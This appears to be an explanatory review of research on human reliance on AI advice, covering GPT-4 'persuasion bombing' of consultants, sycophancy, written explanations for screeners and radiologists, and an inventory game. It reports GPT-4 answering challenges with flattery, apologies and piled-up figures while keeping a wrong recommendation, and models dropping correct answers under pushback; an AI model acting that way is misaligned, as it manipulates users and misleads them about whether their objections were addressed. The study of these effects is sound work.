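A planner who doubts an assistant's answer often says so in the same chat, by asking it to check a figure, pointing out something that doesn't fit, or telling it that it is wrong. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied what happened when management consultants did this with GPT-4. They concluded that the model responded by arguing harder for its original answer, a response they call "persuasion bombing".

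### A task on which GPT-4 did badly

The conversations come from a larger experiment at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). In mid-2023, 373 of the firm's consultants advised the chief executive of a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The researchers designed the case so that the spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to get it wrong even when it had all the material.

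Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. Graders marked each recommendation as right or wrong. Graders who did not know the right answer also rated how coherent and persuasive each memo was, from 1 to 10.

| Group | Consultants | Right recommendation | Coherence | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 |
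| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 |
| GPT-4 and prompting course | 125 | 60.0% | 7.3 | 26 |

Consultants with GPT-4 were faster and wrote better memos than those without it, but they were more likely to choose the wrong brand. There is only weak evidence that the prompting course made wrong choices more common.

GPT-4 also made memos that recommended the wrong brand more coherent. Without AI, these memos scored 5.3 for coherence, and GPT-4 added roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points. Memos that recommended the right brand scored 6.0 when written without AI. A chief executive who judged memos by the quality of their argument would therefore tend to prefer a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it. The comparison is rough because only 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand.

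### How many consultants challenged it

Published accounts of the persuasion study differ on its size. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Both figures can be right if 244 consultants had GPT-4 for the brand task (119 plus 125) and 72 of them tried to validate its output. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in checking AI output, reports 132 validation attempts in its newsletter *Is AI persuasion bombing you*. It attributes them to all 244 consultants, but they presumably came from the 72.

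Walsh also attributes the 4,339 prompts to the 72 consultants, which would be about 60 each. Consultants with GPT-4 spent an average of about 28 minutes on the task, so each of the 72 would have had to send a prompt every 28 seconds. If the prompts came from all 244 consultants, each sent about 18, or one every minute and a half, which is more believable.

If so, only 30% of the consultants challenged GPT-4 at all, and challenges made up about 3% of the prompts. Those 72 consultants made 132 challenges, fewer than two each on average. Setting aside each consultant's first challenge leaves 60, and anyone who challenged GPT-4 three times or more made at least two of those. So at most 30 consultants can have done so, and long arguments occurred in only a small number of conversations.

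### From more data to flattery

The researchers counted a message as an attempt to validate an answer if the consultant checked a fact, exposed an inconsistency or disagreed outright. They sorted the rhetorical tactics in GPT-4's replies into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included apologising for an error while treating it as minor, and laying out calculations conspicuously. Appeals to logic (logos) included comparisons with precise-looking figures that supported the original conclusion. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included agreeing with the consultant, copying their wording, and writing "we" as if the two were partners.

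According to Walsh, GPT-4's replies escalated in three stages. It first added statistics and other information supporting its recommendation. If the consultant pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough and transparent, but kept the same conclusion. If the challenges continued, it drew on a wider mix of all three appeals.

An invented example shows how this could mislead someone. Menswear sales rose from $100 million to $120 million last year and womenswear sales from $100 million to $110 million, so GPT-4 recommends menswear. The consultant has read in an interview that $15 million of the menswear sales came from a one-off clearance of old stock, and she asks whether the recommendation accounts for that. GPT-4 thanks her for an important point. It adds a table of growth rates, figures on the size of the menswear market and three ideas for relying less on discounts,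 and concludes that menswear is still the better choice. When she objects again, it apologises for being unclear, assures her that it has reviewed all the material, and offers to help her plan a menswear strategy.

Without the clearance, menswear sales grew by 5% and womenswear sales by 10%, which answers her question and reverses the recommendation. GPT-4 never subtracted the clearance sales. Its table repeats the figures she had questioned, and the size of the market has nothing to do with the clearance. She now has more reasons to choose menswear but still doesn't know whether her objection was right.

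### What else could explain the replies

Randazzo and colleagues observed these conversations but did not control who challenged GPT-4 or how. To find out whether a challenge causes persuasion, they would need to know how GPT-4 replied to similar messages that didn't challenge it. Those replies may have been persuasive too. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined everyday conversations with five language models and found unprompted persuasion in virtually all the conversations, mostly through appeals to logic and numbers. This suggests that persuasive replies aren't unique to the GPT-4 of 2023, but also makes it less certain that the consultants' challenges triggered GPT-4's persuasive replies.

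The assignment may have contributed. Consultants had to write a persuasive memo to the chief executive, so many had probably asked GPT-4 to argue for a brand. Later replies in the same conversation could have continued that argument.

The coding categories are also broad. Laying out a calculation counts as an appeal to credibility, but a good analyst would do the same when asked to check a number. One reply that Walsh quotes contains an apology for the confusion and a note that the consultant seems not to have provided any financial data, which was useful if true. Skills4Good AI reports that the pattern held "without exception" across all 132 attempts, but few replies could have fallen outside categories this broad.

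Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects to the study on similar grounds. He finds its rhetoric and its AI dated, and doubts that the business case has a correct answer. He adds that, as a business student, he might also defend his approach against a professor's judgement. He thinks language models told to validate an answer respond as people do, which is what their developers designed them to do.

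His doubt about the correct answer is the weaker of his two points. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the same brand, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three. Consultants at one firm have similar training and could share a mistake, but the evidence in the case clearly wasn't evenly balanced. His point about defending an answer is stronger. The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 usually got wrong, so when it defended an answer, it was bound to be defending a mistake most of the time. On a task it usually got right, the same persistence would help users who were about to reject good advice, and might raise their RAIR.

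It is also unclear how much GPT-4's persuasion affected the consultants' decisions. By Dell'Acqua and colleagues' figures, 85 of the 244 people with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand, more than the 72 who challenged it, so some must have chosen wrongly without challenging it. The blurb for the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Validating LLM Output?*, says only that the flood of unrequested data "could" lead users to override their expert judgement. Consultants didn't record a choice of brand before consulting GPT-4, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated to settle the question.

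A companion study of the same 244 people offers some indirect evidence. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that 60% of them worked closely with GPT-4 throughout, probing its suggestions and sometimes pushing back. Another 27% handed over nearly the whole task. The remaining 14%, about 34 people, asked only specific questions, such as the formula for compound annual growth rate, and did the analysis themselves. This last group made the most accurate recommendations, but they chose their own way of working, so they may have been better analysts to begin with. The result differs from Ming's forecasting pilot, where the people who reasoned back and forth with a model did best. The models in that pilot were much better than the people using them, while GPT-4 was worse than the consultants at the brand task.

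### Models that give up correct answers

A planner can't simply learn to ignore an assistant's defence of its answers, because language models also have the opposite fault, known as sycophancy, in which they adopt a user's view even when it is wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites research by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when users asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

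*Certainty robustness* (2026) proposes a test based on the same question and describes the ideal response as keeping a correct answer and changing only a wrong one. Under pushback, the two models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but when they had started with a wrong answer, they switched to the correct one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

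The effect on a user depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If the first of these models answered 100 questions and got 80 right, challenging every answer would turn about 33 right answers into wrong ones and correct two or three of the others. If $p$ is the share of first answers that are right, challenging them all improves accuracy only if

$$0.125\,(1-p) > 0.418\,p, \quad\text{so}\quad p < \frac{0.125}{0.543} \approx 0.23.$$

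A planner would have little use for an assistant that was right less than a quarter of the time. But these were small models, and the rates may be quite different for the large ones that companies usually deploy.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models with about 760,000 replayed conversations. In each, they fixed a question and the model's answer, added one scripted line from the user, and compared the result with the same conversation without that line. The consultants' study lacks this comparison. A model's resistance to one kind of challenge barely predicted its resistance to another. A model that kept its answer when a user asserted the opposite might still change it when the user merely expressed doubt. Models changed their answers far more often when they were close to undecided, but they sometimes changed even answers they had been certain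 of.

The models also changed their answers for different reasons. On questions with a right answer, one reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. A planner can therefore give more weight to a new answer with a calculation she can follow than to an apology followed by a new number.

How a planner words the challenge also matters. Earlier research reviewed in *Not One Belief* (2026) shows that models are swayed by an answer the user states, and will agree even with clearly false arithmetic. If a planner writes "surely it should be 900 units", the assistant may return 900 because she said it. If she asks which sales records the forecast used, the assistant has no number to copy.

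*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) suggests that two separate tendencies explain why models can give in this easily and yet also hold to an answer, as GPT-4 did with the consultants. Models were much less likely to change an answer when the prompt showed that they had already given it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, whether or not the prompt showed their earlier answer. Which tendency is stronger may depend on the question. A model must either keep or change a short factual answer, but it can add an objection to a long recommendation as one more consideration and keep the same conclusion. Nobody has tested this explanation on the consultants' conversations.

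The two faults can appear in the same reply. GPT-4 often apologised to the consultants and told them they were right without changing its recommendation. A consultant who noticed only the apology might have thought that GPT-4 had dealt with the objection. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* points out that most tests record only whether a model changed its answer, so they don't distinguish a model that apologises while keeping its answer from one that argues for it.

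### More persuasive and less accurate

A reply with more facts isn't necessarily more reliable. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

Additional training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative gains, so a model that had shifted opinions by 8 points on average would shift them by about 12 after a 51% increase. Making the models larger or tailoring arguments to the individual had smaller effects. The successful methods worked by getting models to retrieve and use a lot of information quickly. Where these methods made a model more persuasive,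 they also made its claims less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues set out to make models persuasive, and they studied political opinions rather than investment decisions or stock orders. Their experiments don't show that an ordinary planning assistant becomes less accurate when someone challenges it. But their models persuaded people by adding more information, as GPT-4 did in the first stage of its replies to the consultants. A planner who takes a growing number of figures as a sign of careful checking may be swayed by the amount of information, which also makes inaccurate arguments convincing.

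A company could also encourage this by accident. If it refined an assistant to raise the share of recommendations that planners accept, it would reward persuasion, and its measure of success would rise even if the advice got worse.

### What a check outside the chat adds

An assistant's reply to a challenge is useful evidence only if it tends to differ depending on whether the original answer was right. The table compares three ways of deciding which of 100 hypothetical answers to keep when 80 are right. The rates in the second and third rows are invented.

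| Test | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share right among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant defends every answer | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| The assistant defends 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones | 72 | 16 | 82% |
| The planner checks company records, which support 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 76 | 4 | 95% |

In the first row, the planner learns nothing from the assistant's defence, however well argued it is, and in the second she learns very little. She learns more from the records because they don't depend on what the assistant has already said or on how she phrased her doubt. If the assistant abandons half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, she also learns nothing when it changes its answer.

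The assistant's reply can still point the planner to evidence she can check. If it defends a forecast by citing a promotion in the first week of June, she can open the promotions calendar. She can also ask the assistant for the exact record or calculation behind a claim, which she can't do with a one-off written rationale. If the assistant offers only more reasons, she has nothing further to check.

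Walsh reports that the researchers advise companies to train staff to recognise persuasive tactics, ask for neutral replies and check facts outside the chat. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, suggest watching for replies that grow longer or more confident when a user challenges them and keep returning to the same conclusion. A model might also reply this way when its answer is correct, which limits how useful these signs are.

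The researchers also recommend "judge agents", which are separate language models that criticise the first model's output. They didn't test these with the consultants, but other research gives some reason to expect them to help. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted a counter-argument more often when it came as a user's follow-up than when they compared both answers side by side. A planner could therefore open a new session and paste in the assistant's answer and her own without saying which is which. The model would then have no earlier answer of its own to defend and no obvious user's view to agree with.

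Starting a new session removes the social pressure but doesn't add any facts. In the clothing example, a second model that saw only the spreadsheet would also recommend menswear. The consultant would learn more by subtracting the $15 million herself and asking the company's finance department whether the clearance was a one-off.

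## Written reasons attached to a recommendation: proposal screeners and radiologists

GPT-4 gave consultants more reasons when they challenged it, but many decision tools attach reasons to every recommendation before anyone objects. In one experiment, attached reasons made people screening health proposals reject more of them without improving their decisions. In another, radiologists diagnosed most accurately when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step. Participants in both read a fixed text they couldn't question, so the results concern written reasons rather than dialogue. A planner's conversation with an assistant often starts with such a text.

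### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

MIT Solve is a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures. It received more than 2,200 applications in 2024, and its staff usually reject about half at a first screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could help with this step. They drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 submitted to a health equity challenge, and recruited 228 screeners. The researchers counted 72 screeners as experts, all of them staff, reviewers or affiliates of MIT Solve. The other 156 were students or recent graduates.

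A proposal had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's staff regard three as objective: whether the product has reached the prototype stage, whether it addresses the challenge, and whether it uses technology. They regard the other two as subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

GPT-4 assessed each proposal on each criterion, wrote a rationale of about 200 words, and gave a percentage for how likely the proposal was to meet the criterion. The researchers set the pass mark at 75% because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48.

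Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendations alone, or the recommendations with their rationales. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each one. The screeners made 3,002 decisions. The table shows how often they agreed with GPT-4. The first column covers decisions made without AI, so it shows how often they would have agreed anyway.

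| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the rise in agreement came from the recommendation itself. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later paper by the same team (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports the rise as 19%. This must mean percentage points, because a rise from 54% to 73% is a relative increase of about 35%.

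Adding reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, where it raised agreement by a further 12 percentage points. Without AI, 76% of screeners passed these proposals. The recommendation alone changed the minds of about a quarter of the screeners who would otherwise have passed them, and adding reasons raised that share to about two-fifths. Reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria.

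GPT-4 was stricter than the screeners, so following its advice meant rejecting more proposals. Across both forms of advice, screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. The increase was 6.5 points when they saw only the recommendation and 11.5 points when they also saw reasons.

Experts and non-experts responded similarly when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal, but when it recommended passing one, the written reasons mainly influenced the non-experts. "Expert" here meant someone with a connection to MIT Solve, and a staff member who knows the programme well may know little about, say, diagnostic devices for rural clinics.

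### What counted as a correct decision

There is no verifiable answer to whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time, so Lane and colleagues first compared the screeners' choices with quality ratings from external judges. Screeners who saw only the AI's recommendations chose higher-rated proposals than either those without AI or those who also saw reasons.

A 2026 revision of the study counted a decision as correct if it matched that of an independent panel of experts. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) and *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a review of research on AI in product development, both report that bare recommendations improved decisions by this standard but recommendations with reasons did not. The 2025 paper was slightly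 more favourable to reasons. It found that both kinds of advice led to better decisions than no AI, but that reasons added nothing to the bare recommendation.

The agreement rates help explain why reasons didn't improve accuracy. With reasons, screeners still agreed with 88% of GPT-4's passes, but their agreement with its rejections rose from 60% to 65%. That is about five extra rejections for every 100 decisions on proposals GPT-4 rejected. These extra rejections would have improved accuracy only if the panel had also rejected more than half of the proposals involved. Accuracy didn't improve, so the panel presumably would have advanced at least about half of them.

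According to Wright, reasons substantially increased false negatives, which are proposals that the screeners rejected but the panel would have advanced. They also discouraged what the researchers call productive overrides, or correct rejections of flawed advice. A false negative is usually the more serious error at this stage because a rejected proposal gets no second look, while a weak proposal that passes wastes only some of an outside reviewer's time. The 2025 paper also reports some evidence that reasons led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

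The panel's verdict is a reasonable standard, but it depends on how strict the panel was. Screeners without AI passed 68% of the proposals, while GPT-4 passed 42%, partly because the researchers had set its threshold for a pass at 75%. If GPT-4 gave a proposal a 70% chance of meeting the quality criterion, the screener saw a fail. Some of the disagreement was therefore about how strict to be rather than about the merits of a proposal. A stricter panel would have counted more of the extra rejections as correct.

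Wright also describes the 228 screeners as experienced evaluators, but more than two-thirds were students or recent graduates. This matters less than it might because experts responded to rejections in the same way.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested the effect of written reasons on a task with known answers. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 real cases. Each case had a description of about 55 words and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

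The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One had no AI. The other three each read one type of GPT-4 text on every case: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, but this estimate is less certain (0.3 to 14.2). The paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages, but the detailed results show that they are percentage points. Neither of the other two formats was significantly better than no AI.

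In the published example, a 59-year-old woman has pain in an eye that has been blind for years, a mass behind that eye, and masses in her liver. The correct diagnosis is a melanoma that began in the eye and spread. The step-by-step text gave this diagnosis and connected it to the long blindness. The ranked list began with metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of spreading cancer, and didn't include melanoma.

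This example also shows that the groups received advice of different quality, which complicates the comparison. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and 13 when it ranked five diagnoses, counting only the first. If the step-by-step and single-diagnosis versions were otherwise wrong on the same cases, the one extra correct answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

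Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's output was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, accuracy was 78% without AI, 90% with the single diagnosis, 96% with the ranked list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning. They point out that the second check discards the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence for asking GPT-4 to reason step by step than for showing that reasoning to the doctor.

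### When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong

The next table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Where there is a range, the figure depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct.

| What GPT-4 wrote | Gain over no AI | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was right | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
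| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

A radiologist who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis was also wrong, so these figures set an upper limit on each group's accuracy in those cases. At most 70% of diagnoses could have been right with step-by-step reasoning, and at most 20% to 37% with the ranked list, depending on the explanation. Actual accuracy was probably lower, because a radiologist could reject GPT-4's answer and still choose another wrong one.

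Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors in GPT-4's answers. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, but doctors shown the reasoning repeated wrong answers about as often as doctors shown a single diagnosis. The step-by-step group gained mainly on cases where GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 was right more often in that group, and the doctors were somewhat more likely to repeat its correct diagnoses.

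There is also little sign that doctors in the step-by-step group were checking the individual steps. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a flawed explanation, 94% of them gave that diagnosis, compared with 91% when the explanation was correct. They may have recognised the disease from the image and ignored the flaw. With the other two formats, doctors were less likely to give a correct diagnosis when the explanation was flawed. All these comparisons involve few cases, and the step-by-step figure for wrong answers comes from only four.

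The radiology experiment shows that step-by-step reasoning can make people accept more good advice without accepting noticeably more bad advice. In the loan experiment, by contrast, every kind of explanation made people give up more of their own correct decisions. The two experiments can't be compared exactly, because the radiologists didn't record a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's.

The ranked list did badly even though doctors normally consider several possible diagnoses. At about 209 words, it was only slightly longer than the step-by-step text, so length alone can't explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. A planner who asks an assistant for the five most likely causes of a stock shortage might likewise stop looking for others. The radiologists found all three formats about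 equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

### Why reasons helped in one case and not the other

GPT-4 was a better adviser to the radiologists than to the screeners. Its diagnoses were more accurate on average than those of any group of radiologists, with or without its help, so agreeing with it more often tended to raise their accuracy. Written reasons did not benefit the screeners in the same way, because the MIT Solve panel rejected too few of the extra proposals that screeners rejected when given reasons.

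The radiologists could also compare GPT-4's reasons with evidence on the same screen. If the text mentions a mass in the liver, a radiologist can look for it on the scan. A screener can check the application to see whether a product has reached the prototype stage, but no passage in it can confirm that the proposal is too weak to deserve a reviewer's time. The MIT Solve results fit this explanation, since reasons increased agreement with subjective rejections but not with objective ones. This comparison is more informative than the one between the two experiments, because the same people used the same software for both kinds of rejection. However, GPT-4 rejected only 28 proposals, and those it rejected on subjective grounds may have differed from the others in other ways.

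Checking must also be easier than redoing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Examining the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, a researcher quoted in the article, says people engage more with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

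By this standard, the screeners' reasons were too long. Five 200-word rationales take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but the timer allowed two and a half minutes for the rationales and the application together. People spent the same time on each decision in all three conditions, so any time they spent reading GPT-4's reasons left less for the proposal.

Some screeners did look more closely. When GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting a proposal on objective grounds, those who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule it. Lane and colleagues suggest that they disagreed with GPT-4 and were looking for evidence to support their view. The clicks therefore don't show that more checking would have changed other people's decisions.

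Expertise helps readers if it lets them check the reasons. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which people judged images of skin conditions with an AI's help. Plausible explanations swayed lay people but had much less effect on primary care physicians, who know what the conditions look like. MIT Solve's experts had no similar advantage in judging whether a proposal was good enough.

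But the radiologists who saw the ranked list had the same images and training as the others, and still gave GPT-4's wrong first choice in most cases. Reasons that a reader can check help only if she checks them, and the way an assistant presents its answer can discourage her from checking.

### Fluent text as a sign of competence

When people can't check a reason, they may judge it by how well it reads. Lane and colleagues (2025) found that screeners agreed with GPT-4 more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. The consistency was weak evidence, though, because GPT-4 had written all five reasons about the same application.

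In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of showing a text at all from the effect of what it says. All 2,730 judgements came from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so planners may respond to explanations differently.

A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and the same two language models turned its SHAP values into short explanations of the kind a planning assistant might give. In one test, the judges estimated which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into. They always saw the forecast, the input data, the SHAP values and the model's past accuracy. Some also saw that week's explanation, and others saw one written for a different week.

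| Text shown | Correct answers | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 48% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another week's forecast | 46% | 3.90 |

Neither text significantly improved accuracy. The right explanation significantly raised confidence, and the wrong one raised it almost as much, though that increase fell just short of significance. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text caused the increase. But the wrong explanation did have content, since it described the same household and kind of data. The increases were small, and in another version of the test, adding the right explanation did not significantly raise confidence. This is some evidence that a text can reassure people even when it doesn't fit the case they are judging, but the effect may be slight.

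A more serious problem appeared when the researchers corrupted the input data, making past consumption look too low in winter and too high in summer. The judges recognised 30% of the forecasts based on this data as unreliable when they had no explanation, but only 15% when they had one. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the false data, which made a bad forecast sound sensible. The same could happen in a company if a fault recorded only half of a product's sales. The assistant might correctly explain that the forecast fell because recent sales were low, without warning that the sales figures looked wrong.

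A company could easily miss this in an ordinary test. With explanations, the judges also approved slightly more of the good forecasts, 98.3% instead of 95%, although that difference wasn't significant. If $x$ is the share of forecasts that are corrupted, explanations raise the overall share of correct judgements whenever

$$0.033\,(1-x) > 0.15\,x, \quad\text{so}\quad x < \frac{0.033}{0.183} \approx 0.18.$$

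If 5% of forecasts were corrupted, overall accuracy would rise from about 92% to 94%, but the share of corrupted forecasts that went undetected would also rise, from 70% to 85%. The company would have to test the assistant separately on bad data to notice the harm.

Lukassen and colleagues think people might be even more susceptible to fluent text than language models are, but they haven't tested this. Their results are more directly relevant to companies that use one language model to check another, because the checking model in their study did worse when it read the explanation.

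### Two opposing effects in a pricing task

An explanation can encourage both scrutiny and trust in the same person. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, examines this through an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with advice from a fallible AI. Some also saw which features of the item had influenced the AI's recommendation. These explanations were not written arguments, so fluent prose can't have caused the results.

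Matschak and colleagues counted how often people abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong recommendation, the error that lowers RSR. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these errors. But perceived transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the result, both of which were associated with more errors.

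These effects can nearly cancel out. As a made-up example, suppose that explanations prevent six errors per 100 decisions by helping people notice bad advice, but cause four by increasing trust and three by making people feel less responsible. The net effect is one extra error per 100 decisions. A company that compared only overall error rates would conclude that explanations make almost no difference, although they strongly affect how people decide.

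Explanations had no comparable effect on how often people followed good advice to correct a wrong first answer, so in this task they mainly affected whether people resisted bad advice.

The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured trust and responsibility. People who were already inclined to follow the AI may have reported more trust in it, so the experiment can't show that trust caused the errors. The participants also made many similar decisions with little at stake in each. A planner who has to justify a surplus to her manager may find it harder to feel that the AI is responsible, although a written explanation gives her something to show the manager if the order goes wrong.

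## An inventory game with three divisions of authority

A planner's ordering mistake this week changes the stock she starts with next week, whereas the radiologists and proposal screeners judged separate cases. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied orders linked in this way, using a game that gave people three different levels of authority. They also ran the game without people, which shows whether human involvement raised profit.

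### The ordering problem and the standard formula

In each period, the player decides how many units of one product to order. Shipments from earlier orders then arrive, customers buy, and any demand beyond the available stock is lost. Each sale earns a fixed margin $p$, and each leftover unit costs $h$ to hold until the next period. The player can see past demand, the stock on hand, orders that haven't arrived, the promised delivery time, and a description of the product.

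A standard way to calculate such orders is to set a target for the stock on hand plus the stock in transit. If delivery takes $L$ periods, this has to cover demand for $L+1$ periods. With average past demand $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, the target is

$$B = (1+L)\,\bar d + z\sqrt{1+L}\;s.$$

The second term is a safety margin. The value of $z$ depends on $p/(p+h)$, which is roughly the share of periods that should end with stock left over. If a sale earns four times what it costs to hold a unit, that share is 80% and $z$ is 0.84. The order is whatever is missing from the target, up to a cap somewhat above one period's average demand.

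This works well when demand varies around a steady average and deliveries arrive on time. But the formula gives every past period the same weight, so it reacts slowly to a shift in demand. If demand has averaged 100 for 20 periods and then doubles to 200, the average is only 120 five periods later. Lost shipments are a worse problem, because the formula keeps counting them as stock in transit and so orders too little.

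A language model can infer from the dates that a shipment is overdue. Baek and colleagues first tested this without people on 1,320 simulated problems, 600 of them based on sales at the fashion retailer H&M. They scored each method by dividing its profit by the profit from meeting all demand with no leftover stock, counting losses as zero. With Gemini 3 Flash as the language model, the formula scored 0.445 and the model alone 0.494. The best method, at 0.538, gave the model the formula's recommendation and let the model override it.

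The combination helped most when deliveries were unreliable, scoring 0.385 compared with 0.154 for the formula. When demand was steady and deliveries reliable, the formula scored 0.802 and the model alone 0.653, partly because the model treated random variation as a pattern. In one run, demand averaged about 100 and reached 145 by chance. The model treated this as a shift to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period, but demand ranged from 63 to 115 over the next five periods.

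### Three ways to share the decision

In the preregistered classroom experiment, 69 participants played the game with up to three products from the H&M data. Swimwear orders arrived immediately and blazer orders after one period. Trouser orders arrived after one period 75% of the time and otherwise never arrived. The researchers randomly assigned a different way of working to each product so that each participant would try all three ways.

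In one mode, participants saw the formula's recommendation and placed the order themselves. In another, they also saw the language model's recommendation and read its reasoning before ordering. In the third, the model placed the orders, and participants could send it written guidance every four periods.

| Who placed the orders | Help available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | None | 0.376 |
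| Person | Formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model | Formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Language model | Formula's advice and a person's guidance | 0.464 |
| Person | Formula's advice, model's advice and reasoning | 0.534 |

People who read the model's advice did significantly better than people who had only the formula and people who could only guide the model. They also did better than the model working by itself. With guidance, the model's score fell slightly, from 0.482 to 0.464, but this may be chance.

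The guidance may have been too vague or too late. One participant told the model to "make way more generous orders" without specifying how many units to add. A participant who noticed a missing shipment just after a pause had to wait until the next pause to tell the model. Baek and colleagues expect that stronger models, or more frequent and structured guidance, could narrow or even reverse the gap. The result doesn't show that supervising a model is always worse than making the decisions oneself.

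The advisory mode added both a recommended quantity and the reasoning behind it, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. It also provides little evidence about dialogue because, according to the published description, participants read the advice and then ordered without discussing it. The software's instructions to the model allowed for a revised order after feedback.

RAIR and RSR don't fit this game either. Researchers could ask for a first decision before showing the advice, but each order changes the stock in later periods, so they can't treat the decisions as separate cases.

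### A round with a missing shipment

In one simulation without human participants, the formula recommended ordering no strap tops because it counted 936 units as in transit. The language model detected that three shipments had never arrived, reduced the count to 390, and ordered 210. But in the later periods of the trousers game, participants ordered substantially more than the model recommended, which Baek and colleagues attribute to lost orders it had failed to detect.

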